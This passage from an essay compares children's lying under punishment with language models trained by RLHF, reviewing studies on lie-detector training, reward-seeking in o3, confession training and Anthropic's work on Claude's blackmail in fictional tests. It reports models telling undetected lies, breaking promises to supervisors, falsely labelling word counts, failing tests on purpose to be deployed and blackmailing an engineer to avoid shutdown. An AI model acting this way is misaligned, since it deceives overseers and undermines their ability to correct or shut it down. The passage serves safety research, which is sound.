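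The results depended heavily on the training method. With GRPO, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, the rate of deception changed abruptly with the detection rate. When the detector caught less than about 70–75% of the lies in the data, the trained models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. When it caught 95%, only 8% of a trained model's answers were lies. With DPO, in which the model learns from a fixed set of paired answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

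The result also depended on how far training could move the model from its starting point. Developers usually add a term to the score that penalises drifting from an earlier version of the model, which in this case was fairly honest. With a detection rate of around 70%, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero, while a weak one produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. At around 90% detection, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

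These results differ from the simple formula's predictions in both directions. With these scores, lying and telling the truth should score equally well on average at a detection rate of one third, since two undetected lies and one caught lie total 3, as do three truthful answers. But GRPO produced models that lied at detection rates twice that high. The detection rate was measured on lies already in the data, and a model that writes its own answers can find lies that the detector is worse at catching. The earlier illustration of clumsy and subtle concealments showed the same problem.

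The highest-scoring policy was always to tell lies that the detector missed, even when the detector was very good. But training often failed to find that policy and produced an honest model. Cundy and Gleave think that at high detection rates the successful lies were too rare for the reward model to learn from. They warn that larger models may learn from fewer examples, so the same detection rate might not keep a more capable model honest.

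The judges were already rewarding lies that went undetected, so the experiment doesn't show that penalties made honest models inclined to lie. Penalties backed by good detection mostly produced honesty. When detection was poor, they failed to prevent lying and could also make it harder to spot. Among the models that learned to lie, those trained against better detectors told fewer lies that a separate, fixed detector could catch. This is uncomfortably similar to the punitive school, where pupils lied more often and more convincingly. The lies all came from one dataset with simulated judges, and the test questions were similar to those used in training, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the lying would spread to other kinds of questions.

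Cundy and Gleave see a similar problem in the March 2025 OpenAI experiment that Mowshowitz discussed, in which the penalised model learned to hide its intention to cheat.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that behaves well during training may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to do whatever earns a good score. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. In a July 2026 post from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

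The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. Other copies were trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If a model's code matched the grader's stated preference in both cases, the model was probably optimizing for the grader's approval. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. Their choices between users, leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

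They then did the same with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
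| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite in each case. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour a lot. The trend was also uneven in the tests of coding style, with clear increases on two of the four main tests and mixed evidence on the other two.

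The 9% could offer some comfort, since the late version mostly kept its word when it expected honesty to score well. But that honesty seems to depend on what the model thinks the grader wants, so it might not last where nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues worry that penalising such a model's misbehaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward. If so, training has produced something broader than a habit of hiding one misdeed but narrower than a general disposition to deceive, since the model is honest when it expects honesty to score well.

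The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on scores can make a model adapt more to the scorer's preferences, which is one way a penalty could teach a model when to be honest. However, it didn't use RLHF or compare training with and without penalties for lying. Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, which picked up the cheating less strongly, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

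## How far children and models are alike

Pupils at the punitive school and models trained against a lie detector that missed many lies both lied a lot when honesty was poorly rewarded. But children and models learn in very different ways, and some of the differences affect how far findings about children can support a claim about RLHF.

### Fear and scores

A child who lies to avoid being hit expects the punishment, but a model can learn to mislead without expecting anything, because RLHF reinforces misleading answers whenever they score better. This is why Emmons and his colleagues could leave intent out of their definition of deceptive inflation.

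The lack of fear in models barely weakens the claim that penalties can favour concealment, because that argument depends only on the scores. But it weakens the claim about a general disposition to deceive. Fear gives a child a reason to lie about anything to any adult who might hit them. A model that has learned to suppress error messages has no such reason to mislead people about other things, unless training has also taught it something broader, such as what graders like.

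Punishment also means less for a model. To a child, a slap and a missed treat are different experiences. In the simplest form of RLHF each output gets one score, and only the gaps between scores decide which policy comes out ahead. Suppose a policy produces output y with probability π(y), and that output scores r(y). If developers add a constant c to every score, the policy's average score becomes

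Σ π(y)[r(y) + c] = Σ π(y)r(y) + c,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the earlier illustration, admitting a failure scored 0.2, a successful concealment scored 1 and a concealment that the judge caught scored −1. Adding 1 to every score gives 1.2, 2 and 0. As before, concealment scores higher on average than admission whenever the judge catches less than 40% of it, even though no score is negative now and an onlooker might think the developers had switched from punishment to praise.

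Adding a constant to every score can change how behaviours rank when a model is scored at each step of a task whose length can vary. A positive constant favours taking more steps, and a negative one favours finishing early. Even where the constant doesn't change the ranking, it can make some algorithms learn less smoothly.

The comparison is therefore wrong if it means that punishment itself causes the deception. Advice to praise children more and punish them less doesn't translate directly to a model that gets one score per answer. The nearest equivalent is to narrow the gap between the scores for an honest admission and a successful concealment.

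### Feedback as a message

Children may not treat feedback as a quantity to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), give the example of a two-year-old whose parents reward him with candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. An observer can't tell from a single choice like this which lesson he learned, so the researchers built a task with several steps.

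In one online experiment, 39 people trained cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Many rewarded every step towards the house. A dog that took the treats as messages would go to the house, but one that wanted as many treats as possible would walk back and forth along the path forever to keep collecting them. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a treat-maximising dog could exploit by repeating a loop of moves.

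In later experiments, 540 people trained computer programs that learned as they went. In one version the learner was a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and the feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise. People were better at teaching the whole task to programs that treated feedback as messages. The programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but often collected praise there without finishing, and their trainers didn't cut back the praise. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people tended to do at training it.

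The comparison is less reassuring if children usually take feedback as a message. A scolding may work partly because the child understands that lying is wrong, whereas a pure reward-maximiser would learn only the penalty for a detected lie. However, Ho and colleagues studied teachers, and they inferred that children read feedback this way but did not test it. Judges in RLHF also usually rate a whole answer at once, which leaves less room for reward loops like the dog's.

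Understanding the message may not be enough either, because a learner can know what the teacher wants and act on it only while being graded. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 responded strongly to documents about its grader's criteria and kept or broke its promises to match.

### Changing the weights directly

Developers can change any of a model's weights, whereas parents can't directly adjust a child's brain. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope see this as a reason for optimism in their 2023 essay "AI Is Easy to Control", which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They describe role models, rewards and punishments as "crude and error-prone tools" that work on the brain from outside (quoted at length in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents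 say just to rebel, yet most people absorb their culture's values fairly well. Belrose and Pope expect better results from a method that works on the inside.

AI models are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because the circuitry behind it could do more to raise the score if it were used for something else.

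This is a decent argument about a plot that doesn't affect the score. But if a lie raises the score, gradient descent would strengthen whatever produces it, and do so more precisely than any parent could. The researcher Sam Marks raised this problem in a comment on Byrnes's post. Marks agreed that access to the weights is an advantage, but warned that if looking good earns more reward than being good, "good priors won't save us". Developers might stop training before the model learned to deceive its judges, but Marks wanted a stronger case that its good behaviour would then hold up.

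Belrose replied to Byrnes in the same discussion that the optimistic case covers any AI trained by "white-box optimization" rather than "carrot-and-stick incentives". RLHF has features of both, because it adjusts the model's internals but bases those adjustments on a score for visible text.

Access to a model's weights thus doesn't reduce the worry about ordinary RLHF, but it does give developers options that parents lack. They can make the score depend on the model's internal activity, as Cundy and Gleave did with their lie detector, although the result depended on how many lies the detector caught. Better detectors may take a while because, as *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out, having the weights is far from understanding what goes on in them. Developers can also train copies of one model with and without a penalty and compare them, whereas researchers can't send the same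 child to both West African schools.

### What each learner starts with

Byrnes also thinks Belrose and Pope give parents too much credit. He thinks evolution made people want to fit in and be liked, and that saying society shapes children into kind adults is almost as absurd as saying it gives them four-chambered hearts. He allows for exceptions such as severe neglect. But the comparison goes too far for honesty, since one small lie from an adult made older children lie much more in Hays and Carver's experiment.

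Byrnes describes a mechanism he calls Approval Reward in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). Your brain generates a reward when someone you are with seems pleased with you, and also when you merely imagine what that person would think, so the reward responds to thoughts that nobody else can see. Byrnes argues that this is why people take pride in following rules when they are alone. He contrasts them with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing that it has followed a rule. He expects such a robot to come to want to be noticed following rules.

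If Byrnes is right, the hopeful story about the child and the candy depends on something RLHF doesn't supply. Being told off works on most children because they already care what their parents think. But the brain circuit behind Approval Reward is his own hypothesis, and he has doubts about how much it explains. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues both sides of whether people would stay honest without some small chance of being caught. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. But he also observes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. If human honesty does need that small chance of being caught, children are more like Byrnes's robot than his theory suggests.

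The contrast is even less clear for language models because they learn from text that people wrote. Byrnes accepts that they show some approval-seeking behaviour as a result but declines to predict whether it will last as they become more capable.

Byrnes thinks RLHF hasn't yet produced schemers partly because models start by learning from human text. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that developers can keep RLHF's changes small because a model already gets most of its abilities from predicting text. If they let RLHF run too far, he expects harmless nonsense, such as a model that repeats the word "bean", rather than a cunning plan. A system that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would need much bigger changes to be useful. Byrnes also expects heavy training on tasks with automatic checks to dilute the good behaviour that models pick up from text.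 Developers have greatly expanded that kind of training, so his reasons for not worrying about RLHF now apply to a smaller share of a model's training.

The text a language model learns from contains lies as well as arguments for honesty. A toddler has to discover that a false "no" can work, but a model has processed many descriptions of people getting away with things before anyone penalises it. This makes training more likely to produce concealment. It also makes it harder to conclude that penalties caused a trained model's misbehaviour, just as toddlers' first lies are poor evidence of a harsh upbringing.

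In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to stop an engineer shutting them down. They considered whether rewards in training had accidentally encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness also reduced the misbehaviour, which it probably wouldn't have done if that kind of training had been the cause.

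### Rewarding a confession

Evans advises parents to give a child who confesses a lighter punishment. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that goes further and doesn't penalize a model at all for what it confesses. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the main answer's score. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for the confession.

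On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess was higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where it obeyed. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In one test, the model had to write sentences of set lengths for a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge increasingly accepted these false labels. The researchers used the same judge to train the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they covered nearly all of its failures.

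Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model may cheat on a task and still confess honestly, because the truth is usually easier to tell than an elaborate lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking it earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can point to the trick it used.

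Children in the peeking test also lied much less when they expected no punishment and heard that the truth would please the adult. But Barak and colleagues' explanation depends on the judge being able to check an honest account, not on pleasing anyone. It may not hold when the judge can't follow the work even after the trick is pointed out.

In a later round of training, the confessions generally got better at identifying misbehaviour but seemed to get worse on one test. The test included a warning that the model wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the confessions that counted as failures, the model admitted to wrong answers but didn't say it had given them to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases, which seems generous because the motive distinguishes sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

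OpenAI trained the model on a fairly small scale. The company presents confessions as a way to detect misbehaviour and does not claim that they prevent it. The model sometimes confessed to things it had hidden in its main answer. Training made it more honest when asked for a confession, which is useful to a developer, but parents mean more than that by an honest child.

### Giving reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the blackmail problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like the ones in the tests. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write new responses that both resisted the temptation and discussed the ethics of the situation, and trained on those. In a third approach, they used examples in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's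 statement of how Claude should behave and why.

The tests gave an AI the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These are the approximate average rates of misbehaviour:

| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
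| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice looked least like the tests and needed the least text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better.

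The experiment didn't compare explanations with penalties, so it doesn't show that parents do better to explain rules than to punish. In most of the tests the model learned by imitating written examples, and good behaviour carried over better when the examples included reasons. The tests also didn't measure whether a model hides its failures from a grader. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

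Stories had some effect on models, as they did on the children who heard about George Washington and the cherry tree. Training one model on documents about its constitution and fiction about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail.

Although the results are similar, Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the stories worked on the model by changing its predictions about how an AI character behaves, which it had learned largely from science fiction. This has no obvious counterpart in children. A child who hears about the cherry tree already has a self and a parent to please, and probably learns that owning up can earn praise. Many of the AI stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether that was necessary, or whether any stories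 about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.
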